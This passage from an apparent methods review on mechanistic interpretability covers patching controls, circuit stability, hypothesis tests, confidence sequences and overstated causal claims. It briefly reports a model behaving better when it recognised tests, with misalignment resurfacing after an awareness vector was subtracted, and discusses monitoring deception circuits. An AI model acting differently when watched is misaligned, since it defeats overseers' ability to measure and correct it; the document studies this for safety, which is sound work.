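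2. **The ratio.** Divide the learned effect by the whole-state effect. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the objective's choice of direction, and don't treat it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. **The absence of a whole-state effect.** If the learned patch has an effect but the whole-state patch has none above zero, don't conclude that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the learned patch with attention frozen. The results below come from the film review, with effects in multiples of $T$.

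| Site | Learned effect | Whole-state effect | Ratio | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | No excess |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | Mostly excess, and 89% of the effect runs through attention |
| Final state | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | Excess that doesn't run through attention |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | About 0 | None | No evidence that the network uses this site |

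Patching a direction alone may miss something that the site contributes together with another region, so a ratio below 1 doesn't count against a method. A whole-state effect near zero isn't conclusive either, because the check adds at most one other region and would miss a signal that needs three regions at once.

The comparison also needs pairs for which the hypothesis predicts the source's own answer. In the addition example, copying a whole state that holds all three numbers from (4, 5, 7) into (1, 2, 3) gives 16, but the $a+b$ hypothesis predicts 12. If the source has the same $c$ as the base, as (4, 5, 3) does, the patch and the hypothesis both give 12, so the whole-state patch is a fair reference.

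### Controls to run

No single control catches every problem. In the three-neuron network, copying the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as copying the whole hidden state, so its ratio of 1 doesn't reveal the problem. Copying only the two neurons that the direction involves does reveal it, because that has no effect. Testing on held-out pairs can expose a map that has memorised its training examples, but it doesn't remove an excess that applies to every example. On new sentence templates for the two-names task, cross-entropy DAS still exceeded $T$ in all 13 cases that Tanyel and Ayvaz tested.

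| Control | How to run it | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | Train the same kind of map on the same architecture with random weights | A map flexible enough to supply the answers itself | A misleading direction that exists only in the trained network |
| Whole-state patch | Copy the full state at the same site, using pairs for which the algorithm predicts the source's own answer | An effect larger than the network produces there, or one it doesn't produce at all | A wrong direction whose effect is no larger than that of the whole state |
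| Held-out pairs | Test on names, numbers and templates that the map has never seen | Memorised examples | An excess that is the same for familiar and new examples |
| Restricted map | Fix the type of map and the number of dimensions before testing, then report how IIA changes with more flexible maps | A score that depends on the map's complexity | Variables stored in a form that the map can't express, and dormant pathways along a single direction |

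## Sample sizes, baselines and uncertainty

A researcher can choose the right intervention and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The measured effect may differ on a new batch of prompts, or an arbitrary change to the network may produce an effect just as large.

### How much circuits change between samples

An automatic circuit search scores every connection on each prompt, averages the scores and keeps the connections with the highest averages. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how stable the result is. When they computed the scores exactly in GPT-2 small, by patching one connection at a time, the standard deviation of a connection's score across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP, a faster approximation based on gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

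They then created 100 datasets from each original one by bootstrap resampling, which draws prompts at random and allows repeats. They ran the search on each dataset and compared every pair of circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections the two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them.

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
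| Subject-verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Two names | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Greater-Than | – | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The average overlap is 0.56, which means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections. Overlap was higher with newly generated datasets (0.79) or paraphrased prompts (0.80), and the researchers infer that the mechanism is more robust to such shifts than to sampling noise. But bootstrap resampling imitates drawing new prompts, so it shouldn't cause much more variation than new prompts do. The datasets probably differed in other ways. For Llama-3.2-1B on the two-names task, circuits from bootstrap samples disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets.

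The search settings mattered even more. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two search variants found two-names circuits of six and nine connections with only one in common, an overlap of 0.071. However, each circuit disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts, so neither was a good explanation. The result is a reason not to accept whatever a search returns, but it is weaker evidence about circuits that have passed a faithfulness test. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. In the table, only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement meets that standard.

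Some of the instability comes from the scoring method. EAP-IG, a more accurate version of EAP, moves the input from the corrupted to the clean prompt in small steps, then multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead multiply each step's gradient by the activation's change in that step. Suppose an activation rises by 1 in the first step, when the gradient is 0, and stays constant in the second, when the gradient is 2. EAP-IG gives a score of 1, even though the activation had no effect on the output while it was changing. The new method gives 0. Across four models and three tasks, the new method's circuits overlapped between samples at least as much as EAP-IG's.

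Differences between phrasings remained even with better scoring. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. This can fit with the 0.80 overlap for paraphrases if each paraphrased dataset averages over a similar mixture of templates. Wu and colleagues conclude that a single circuit for a whole task may not exist, and recommend searching for circuits separately in each template.

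They are less worried about extreme faithfulness scores on some individual prompts. The score divides by the size of the full model's behaviour, so it becomes extreme when that size is near zero. If the model's behaviour measures 0.01 and the circuit's measures 0.21, the circuit scores 2,100%, although the two differ by only 0.2. Also reporting the plain difference makes such cases easy to recognise.

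### Comparing an ablation with an arbitrary change

Even a stable effect may be unremarkable, because some places in a network are sensitive to any disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* separates this sensitivity from the loss of what a component computed. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention blocks with blocks of another type, called Mamba. Replacing a block's output $x$ with its average $\bar{x}$ adds the change $\Delta = \bar{x} - x$ to the residual stream. The control adds the same numbers in a shuffled order, so the change has the same size and enters at the same place, but its content is scrambled. The content effect of a block is

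$$C = \text{accuracy after the shuffled change} - \text{accuracy after the real ablation}$$

The null hypothesis is that $C$ is zero, meaning that the real ablation does no more damage than a scrambled change of the same size. Failing to reject this doesn't prove the two are equal, since the test may be too weak to detect a difference. The study therefore also tests the opposite null hypothesis, that $C$ is at least 0.10 percentage points from zero. It rejects this if the 90% confidence interval for $C$ lies entirely between −0.10 and +0.10.

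On 50,000 images, the smallest MambaVision model had an average content effect of −0.016 points, with an interval from −0.044 to +0.016. A scrambled change would therefore have done most of the damage that removing a single block did. The same test detected content effects in two image classifiers without Mamba blocks. In DeiT-Small, seven of 12 layers had significant effects, and the real ablation did up to 4.2 points more damage than the control.

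MambaVision's result is partly due to how little its blocks matter individually. Removing one lowered performance by 0.34 points on average, compared with 2.10 in DeiT-Small and 1.66 in Swin-T, the other comparison model. If removing a block lowers performance by only 0.1 points, its content can hardly have an effect of 1 point. Relative to the drop from removal, content mattered about as much in MambaVision as in Swin-T. The results were different for groups of blocks. Removing all the attention blocks together lowered performance by 20.6 points, while shuffled changes to the same blocks, aligned with one another as the real ones are, lowered it by 7.8.

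A researcher needs several random controls, because one may be unusual. In the first block of Swin-T, the content effect was 1.65 points when measured against one shuffle and 0.32 against the average of ten. Shuffling can also do more damage than the ablation it imitates, since it may put large values in positions that normally hold small ones. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, shuffling lowered performance by 10.1 points and the real ablation by 1.4. The study therefore repeated the test with a control that flips signs at random but keeps each value's magnitude and position, and MambaVision's average content effect was again close to zero.

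### Comparing a circuit with random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed five tests for circuits, each with its own null hypothesis.

| Test | Null hypothesis | What rejecting it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit and the full model outscore each other about equally often | The circuit performs differently from the model |
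| Independence | With the circuit removed, the rest of the network's scores are unrelated to the full model's | Relevant information remains outside the circuit |
| Minimality | Removing a given connection matters more than removing a randomly added one, in over 90% of comparisons | The connection is unnecessary |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | The circuit beats at least 90% of random circuits |
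| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more harm than removing a random circuit at most 90% of the time | Removing the circuit is unusually harmful |

In the first three tests, the null hypothesis describes a good circuit, so a circuit passes unless that hypothesis is rejected. A small test set makes passing easier, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a flawed circuit. In the last two tests, a circuit passes only if the null hypothesis is rejected. Shi and colleagues used 100 random circuits and a 5% significance level, so a circuit has to beat at least 96 of them to pass.

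Two circuits built into small transformers passed the first three tests. The published circuits for the two-names task and for Greater-Than failed all three, but were still significantly more faithful than random circuits, even those with 90% of the model's connections. About 20% of the connections in the two-names circuit, and about half of those in the Greater-Than circuit, could be removed without making the circuit less faithful.

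All four circuits found in trained models passed the partial necessity test when the random circuits came from the rest of the model. One of the four failed when the random circuits came from the whole model and so could include parts of the circuit under test.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes another null hypothesis, that the explanation arises from random computation. To test it, a researcher applies the same method to $B$ copies of the network with randomised weights and counts how many, $k$, score at least as well as the real network. The p-value is $(k+1)/(B+1)$. If none of 99 random networks scores as well, the p-value is 0.01.

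### Choosing the best of many components

A researcher who tests many components and reports the best one will usually overstate its effect. In this invented example, five heads each have a true effect of 0.10 on the logit difference, and their measured effects differ only because each set of prompts is small.

| Head | First set of prompts | Second set of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.13 |
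| B | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| D | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| E | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Head B ranks first on the first set, where its measured effect is more than twice its true effect, but it does not stand out on the second. This overestimate grows with the number of candidates. If all 144 heads in GPT-2 small had a true effect of 0.10, and the measurement errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the largest measured effect would average about 0.23. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes the same bias in rankings of language models, where sorting by score selects for favorable errors as well as ability.

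The remedy is to measure the chosen component again on prompts that weren't used to choose it. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses one set of prompts to choose its heads, a second to compute the replacement values, and a third only to measure the effect. It keeps the sets separate so that reused names or sentence templates can't inflate the result.

Selecting prompts also changes what the result applies to. *ObserverBench* assigned 3,072 prompts to separate sets before scoring them, then kept only those on which the model already preferred the right answer over two alternatives by a set margin. The right answer was the model's top prediction on only 24% of the unfiltered prompts. The results therefore apply to how the model distinguishes the three candidates when it already does so correctly, not to how it performs the task in general.

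### Stopping early and choosing tests along the way

For a score between 0 and 1, a standard 95% confidence interval that makes no assumption about how the scores vary extends this far on each side of the average:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

With $n = 1{,}000$ interchange interventions, the margin of error is 0.043, so an IIA of 90% is compatible with a true value from about 86% to 94%. This margin holds only if the researcher fixed $n$ in advance. Someone who checks after every 100 tests and stops when the result looks good has many chances to be misled by luck.

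Asiaee's method replaces the single interval with a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after every test. With at least 95% probability, all the intervals contain the true average, so the researcher can check the results at any time and stop for any reason. The simplest version divides the 5% chance of error among all possible stopping points, which widens the margin at 1,000 tests from 0.043 to 0.095. A more efficient version uses a hypothetical gambler who bets against each possible value of the true average. If a value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20 when betting against it, so the method excludes any value for which this happens. These intervals narrow quickly when the scores vary little.

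The researcher may also test more of the kinds of intervention that have failed so far, as long as each intervention is chosen before its result is known. Weighting the results then keeps the estimand the same. If a swap makes up 10% of the stated population but 40% of the tests, each of its results gets a weight of one quarter. A fixed share of the tests still comes from the stated population, which limits how large any weight can become.

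Asiaee applies the method to two classes of claim. The first is that a simpler object, such as an algorithm or a compressed network, behaves like the original network under matching interventions, and the score is how often they agree. The second is that a component supports a behaviour, and the score is how much of the behaviour returns when the researcher restores the component. The statistics are the same, but a narrow interval for one score is not evidence for the other claim. A claim about a circuit can belong to either class, depending on whether the researcher treats the circuit as a replacement for the model or as a set of influential parts.

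The first class was tested on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. When each internal variable had a 50% chance of being swapped, none of the compressed versions could be shown to agree with the network at least 90% of the time, and the highest estimate was 69%. At a 10% chance, 64 tests were enough to show that one version met the 90% standard, while the simpler intervals required 1,141 tests.

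For the second class, Asiaee restored heads in GPT-2 small on the two-names task. Restoring 13 heads recovered 97.2% of the behaviour, and 102 tests were enough to show that the true figure was at least 90%. Restoring only the three name movers recovered 96.4%, and it took 110 tests to show the same minimum. The other ten heads may still matter, because the restored name movers already carry the results of earlier computation.

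Focusing tests on likely failures gave valid results but took more runs. To show that a poor compressed version agreed less than 70% of the time, random tests needed a median of 88 runs and the adaptive method 118. To show that a good one agreed at least 90% of the time, they needed 1,217 and 3,800. Asiaee also notes that the intervals cover only the error in estimating a score, so even a dormant pathway can have a very narrow interval. If a researcher compares $K$ components and reports the best, each interval must allow only $1/K$ of the usual chance of error.

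### What a null result excludes

After the transfer tests described earlier, Quirke tried to switch the operation inside longer calculations, such as $(a+b) \times c$, by adding a direction to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B. The model gave the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials. The 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 0 to 0.109. The upper limit is the rate $p$ at which 32 failures in a row would have a probability of only 2.5%:

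$$(1-p)^{32} = 0.025, \qquad p = 1 - 0.025^{1/32} \approx 0.109$$

The 32 failures in a row exclude a large effect but not a small one. Quirke had chosen a success rate of 30% as a reference before the test, and at that rate 32 straight failures would happen in about one of every 90,000 such tests. At a true rate of 5%, they would happen 19% of the time. Lowering the upper limit on the success rate to 1% would take about 370 trials without a success.

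This calculation also assumes that the intervention could have worked. Adding the direction too weakly, or at a layer where nothing uses it, would have given 0 of 32 whether or not the model has a transferable state. Quirke checked that the added direction measurably changed the output without changing answers that should have stayed the same. For the multiplication problems, it had a strong effect when pushing towards one operation but almost none when pushing towards the other, so the second zero is much weaker evidence.

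A positive control must also show that the same kind of intervention, at the same layer, can switch the operation when a suitable state is present. Quirke had no such control for these calculations. One of the positive controls described earlier used prompts that left the task open, and the other used a different model. The zeros are therefore evidence only against this direction at this layer. A similar attempt with a Llama model failed its preliminary checks before any direction was added, and Quirke treats it as no evidence either way.

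## Reporting the result without overstating it

A sound experiment can still mislead if the paper claims more than the experiment tested. To measure how often this happens, Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers and placed each on Pearl's ladder twice, once for the method and once for the wording. A claim has a gap if its wording is on a higher rung than its method. The gap is two rungs if a paper reports a probe's accuracy and concludes that the model "encodes" a concept, and one rung if it patches some activations and claims to have found "the circuit".

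Of the 185 scorable claims, 53.5% had a gap, with a 95% interval from about 44% to 63%. The gap was one rung for 76 claims and two for 23. The rate was nearly the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so a shortage of space doesn't explain the gaps. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, at 64%, and applied papers the lowest, at 35%.

These figures depend heavily on the coding rules. "May encode" counted the same as "encodes", and "the circuit" in an abstract counted even if the paper later allowed for other circuits. The rate falls to 47.0% if one ignores gaps that came only from a definite article or a conventional verb.

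The choice of coder made a larger difference. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, did the main coding with human oversight. Joshi and colleagues then gave the same claims and instructions to seven models, which found gaps in 34.4% to 65.6% of the claims. Opus 4.5 was one of the seven and, working from a fixed prompt, found gaps in only 41.9% this time. All seven agreed on the rung of the wording for about a third of the claims.

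The rules are also inconsistent. The codebook puts "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, but the same paper's checklist for authors treats "X encodes Y" as an association, so a probing paper that writes "encodes" has no gap under the checklist. The codebook also counts any claim of "necessary" based on an ablation as a gap, although two runs on the same prompt can show whether the model needed a component for that prompt.

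Joshi and colleagues present the rate as a measure of how easily readers could be misled, not as evidence that the findings are wrong. One paper in their sample described its work as fully reverse-engineering an algorithm, which by their rules was more than its method could establish. Several groups have since replicated the paper's findings.

### Unstated assumptions

A second audit looked at identification assumptions instead of wording. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for a measured effect to support a causal conclusion. For example, a researcher who patches a circuit assumes that the patch doesn't open a dormant pathway and that the logit difference captures the behaviour of interest.

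Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten papers, including the original study of the two-names circuit. None had a section stating its identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five papers offered a validation score, such as faithfulness, as causal support without saying what else had to be true, and three did so in part. The other two separated the score from the assumptions, and both were critiques of existing methods.

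Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers independently. Neither coder found a section on assumptions in any of them. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that used a validation score in place of assumptions, depending on how they resolved the coders' disagreements.

They acknowledge that they chose the papers by hand, that one person coded the first ten, and that the results can't show how common the problem is in the field. The two coders agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions for only 57% of the papers. Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

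The larger audit has a more serious weakness because its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract rarely shows whether the main text has a section on assumptions. Lin and Liu call its result of zero out of 30 robust, but it adds little to the zero out of ten.

A missing section also doesn't mean that nobody tested the assumption. Lin and Liu criticise Wang and colleagues for not stating the assumption that their circuit includes every pathway for the two-names task. But Wang and colleagues tested the circuit for completeness and reported that it failed the hardest version of the test.

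### Proposals for better reporting

Lin and Liu want conferences to add five requirements to their submission checklists:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each one.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the result would change without it, or say what finding would count against it.
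5. Discuss what would remain of the conclusion if the main assumptions failed.

The example to follow is econometrics, where authors who claim a causal effect normally state the assumptions behind it. Lin and Liu don't require any particular theory of causation.

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to report the estimand, the intervention class and the equivalence class. The intervention class is the set of manipulations that the claim covers. The equivalence class is the set of explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart. In the three-number addition example, an interchange test gives the same result whether a site holds $a+b$ or holds $a$ and $b$ separately, so the researcher should name both possibilities. *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026) similarly argues that researchers who claim to have found a mechanism should report all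 the explanations that remain instead of choosing one.

Authors can follow these rules and still be wrong about their own experiment. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) therefore want other people to keep checking results after publication. They begin with two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting accounts of how a network carries out group operations, a generalisation of arithmetic. A third study found that both accounts were partly right, but that the studies' methods had made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for replications, negative results and criticism, guidelines based on the discussions there, and software that links each claim to its evidence. If someone refutes that evidence, the software would warn everyone who follows a claim that depends on it.

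In one example of an audit, an invented study examines a model that reads descriptions of patients and flags possible heart attacks. The study used activation patching to find the components behind the "urgent" label. The auditors approve of its prompts and reproduce its main plots, but notice that it measured only the probability of "urgent". When they use the logit difference between "urgent" and "non urgent" instead, several of the components the study identified as important have almost no effect or a negative one. The components did raise the probability of "urgent", but that isn't evidence that they influence the choice between the two labels. Replication alone would not have revealed this problem, because the original measurement was reproducible.

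*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, an October 2026 survey of 138 studies, lists the published observation separately from its own interpretation for 28 cases. In one case, an intervention on Gemma-2-2B's sentiment features improved a classification score by 37.19 points with one prompt template and by 2.96 with another. The survey's interpretation is that the benefit depends on the prompt, and the entry notes that the study didn't isolate the reason. The survey also distinguishes between what it didn't assess and what the original authors said they hadn't tested, and treats neither as a negative result.

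All four proposals assess individual claims rather than grade whole papers, and all aim to show readers which alternatives remain. They differ on who should do this. Lin and Liu, like Joshi and colleagues, assign it mainly to authors, Lan and colleagues to a community of reviewers, and the survey to its own writers. They also differ on how binding the rules should be. Lin and Liu want conferences to adopt theirs, whereas Joshi and colleagues say that their checklist shouldn't make publication harder. Lan and colleagues warn that passing an audit doesn't prove a result correct.

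The author's statement and the outside check reveal different errors. An author knows which prompts and components they tried before settling on the published ones. An outsider is more likely to question a choice that the author took for granted, such as the measure in the heart-attack study.

### A reporting template

The template below combines these proposals with the tests described in earlier sections. The example has invented numbers.

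| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim type | Necessity, sufficiency, transfer or structure | Necessity |
| Component | The exact part and token positions, and whether other parts may respond | Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small at the last token, with later components free to respond |
| Replacement value | What went in, and where it came from | The head's average output over 500 sentences with three unrelated names |
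| Prompts | The population, the number, and whether they helped choose the component | 1,000 two-names sentences, half from each template, none used to choose the head |
| Measure | The output score and the method of averaging | Mean logit difference, as a percentage of the unaltered model's mean |
| Effect | The size, with an interval | 12% lower (95% interval: 10% to 14%) |
| Controls | What the same intervention did elsewhere | Ten random heads: 1% lower on average. Head 9.9 on a copying task: 1% lower |
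| Not tested | Alternatives and settings that remain open | Other replacement values, removal together with the backup heads, and other models |

The claim type comes first so that readers know which controls to expect. A transfer claim, for example, needs a patch from a prompt that calls for the same computation. For a structural claim, the component row should also include the alignment map and whether the researcher fixed it in advance or learned it. If the map was learned, the controls should include the effect of copying the whole state.

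If a claim depends on a threshold, such as an IIA of at least 90%, the researcher should set the threshold before seeing the results and report when they set it. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that this stops researchers from quietly replacing a failed claim with a weaker one. They can still report the weaker claim, but readers will know that they made it after the original failed.

### Five sentences, rewritten

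Joshi and colleagues found that well-calibrated papers tend to use verbs that describe what the method did, as in "probes fail to generalise", rather than what the model does internally. The rewritten sentences below do the same, using results from earlier sections.

| Claim type | Overstated | Strongest version that the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | "These five heads are GPT-2 small's copying heads." | "Zeroing one of these five heads lowers the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average on new copying problems, compared with 0.029 for randomly drawn heads. The effect may not be specific to copying." |
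| Necessity (weak effect) | "GPT-2 small does not need its name movers." | "Zeroing the three name movers lowers the logit difference on the two-names task only from 2.57 to 2.29, but it falls to about 1.72 if we hold the eight backup heads at their normal outputs." |
| Sufficiency | "We found the circuit for the two-names task." | "When we replace all other heads' outputs with averages over sentences with three unrelated names, these 26 heads keep 87% of the full model's mean logit difference. Other circuits may do as well." |
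| Transfer | "Head L0H0 carries the instruction to add." | "Zeroing head L0H0 impairs Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers about clock times, and restoring its output at prompt positions repairs 82% of the damage. Moving its state from addition to subtraction prompts had no more effect than moving it between subtraction prompts." |
| Structure | "The model computes whether one word entails the other." | "When we swapped a learned subspace, the model always gave the answer predicted by an algorithm with a variable for entailment. But the subspace splits into one part for each word, which suggests that the model stores the words there and not the relation." |

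Cautious wording doesn't always weaken a claim. The second rewrite is more informative than the original because it states that the name movers contribute to the answer and that the backup heads make up for part of their loss. "The name movers may not be necessary" would have been vaguer without being more accurate.

The fourth keeps the positive part of Quirke's result and drops only the meaning that the original sentence gave to the head's state.

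The rewritten sentences are too long for most abstracts. A shorter version is fine if it keeps the claim type and the main restriction, as in "Five heads matter for copying in GPT-2 small, though perhaps not only for copying." The full details can go in the template.

### Is a useful result enough?

Some researchers think the field should worry less about proving mechanisms and more about solving practical problems. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, for example, has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team recommends measuring progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests chosen because success on them should indicate progress towards the real goal.

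The team argues partly from its own experience. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them mostly by how accurately they could rebuild activations from a few features. These scores improved, but the team couldn't tell how much the improvement mattered. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it tested whether probes built on these features would work better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly didn't.

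A second example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. This exposed a problem with the tests without requiring proof that the vector was the model's own representation of being tested.

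Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. They cite the same disappointing probes, and say the training data hadn't determined which features would carry over to new data. The example supports both sides, because a practical test revealed the failure, while causal analysis explains what was missing and could help predict the next failure.

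*Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the pragmatic approach but warns that the more researchers optimise a proxy, the more likely it is to drift from the goal (Goodhart's law). Lan and colleagues add that a claim such as "this vector steers the model well" still needs a definition of "well" and tests that resemble real use. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues also want researchers to judge interpretability by the decisions it makes possible, but they ask for evidence that it beats simpler methods such as prompting and fine-tuning.

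The dispute mostly disappears when claims about usefulness are separated from claims about mechanism. As the sparse-autoencoder survey notes, a feature can remain useful for control even if the explanation of its role is wrong. "Subtracting this vector raised the measured rate from 0% to about 8%" is a claim about an intervention, and it can be true whatever the vector represents. "The model misbehaves 8% of the time when it doesn't know that it is being tested" is a much stronger claim, because it requires that the subtraction completely removed the awareness and didn't itself cause any misbehaviour. According to the DeepMind team, the subtraction only partly solved the problem, so the first condition probably didn't hold.

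### The cost of careful reporting

Careful reporting takes time, and formal rules could discourage exploration in a young field. Lin and Liu reply that they ask authors only to state what their interventions already assume, and that a paper can avoid the requirements by describing its results without causal language. They accept that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to look for real tests. Lan and colleagues favour minimal guidelines that the community can revise. They expect such guidelines to last because general methods such as activation patching have stayed in use longer than many specific techniques. Joshi and colleagues argue that stating assumptions early can save experiments later, though none of these papers measures this effect.

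Most of the work in avoiding overstatement is running the controls. Changing "the circuit" to "a circuit" is easy, but testing a circuit against 100 random ones takes computing time. Lan and colleagues concede that exhaustive tests could take too much computing time on the largest models. A researcher who doesn't have the compute for a control can still list it as not tested.

Automatic checks of wording are already cheap. Joshi and colleagues estimate that repeating their coding with models cost about $139 in total. But the models' labels differed so much that they are more useful for finding sentences to reconsider than for deciding whether to accept a paper.

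### When a safety audit relies on the wording

Joshi and colleagues counted hedged claims as if they were unhedged because a policymaker who skims the abstract may miss the hedge. The reader of a safety audit may be deciding whether to release a model or which safeguards to use, and each kind of overstatement can lead to a different mistake.

Suppose auditors report that developers removed "the component responsible for deception", when the experiment showed only that ablating it lowered the rate of deceptive answers on 500 prompts. The model may still deceive on other prompts, or other components may compensate for the missing one, but a reader may conclude from the report that the model can no longer deceive.

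An overstated sufficiency claim could weaken monitoring. If a report says that "the deception circuit" has 20 heads, an engineer might monitor only those heads and miss deception produced by other parts of the model.

The danger with transfer claims is that a safeguard may work only under the conditions in which it was tested. For example, a refusal vector may fail on new jailbreaks. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier work in which edits to a model's knowledge stopped working when the question was paraphrased.

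A mistaken structural claim can lead people to repair the wrong components. In the heart-attack example, Lan and colleagues suggest that a hospital could respond to new clinical guidelines by retraining only the relevant components. If the audit had accepted the original measure, the hospital might have retrained components that had little influence on the decision.

The law doesn't yet settle how much evidence such explanations need. The European Union's AI Act requires systems to be transparent enough that the organisations deploying them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. But Lan and colleagues note that the Act doesn't make clear how much transparency is enough, and that its accompanying guidance acknowledges this. Auditors who cite an interpretability result will have to judge that themselves, and they can do so only if the researchers report what they changed, on which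 prompts, and what they left untested.
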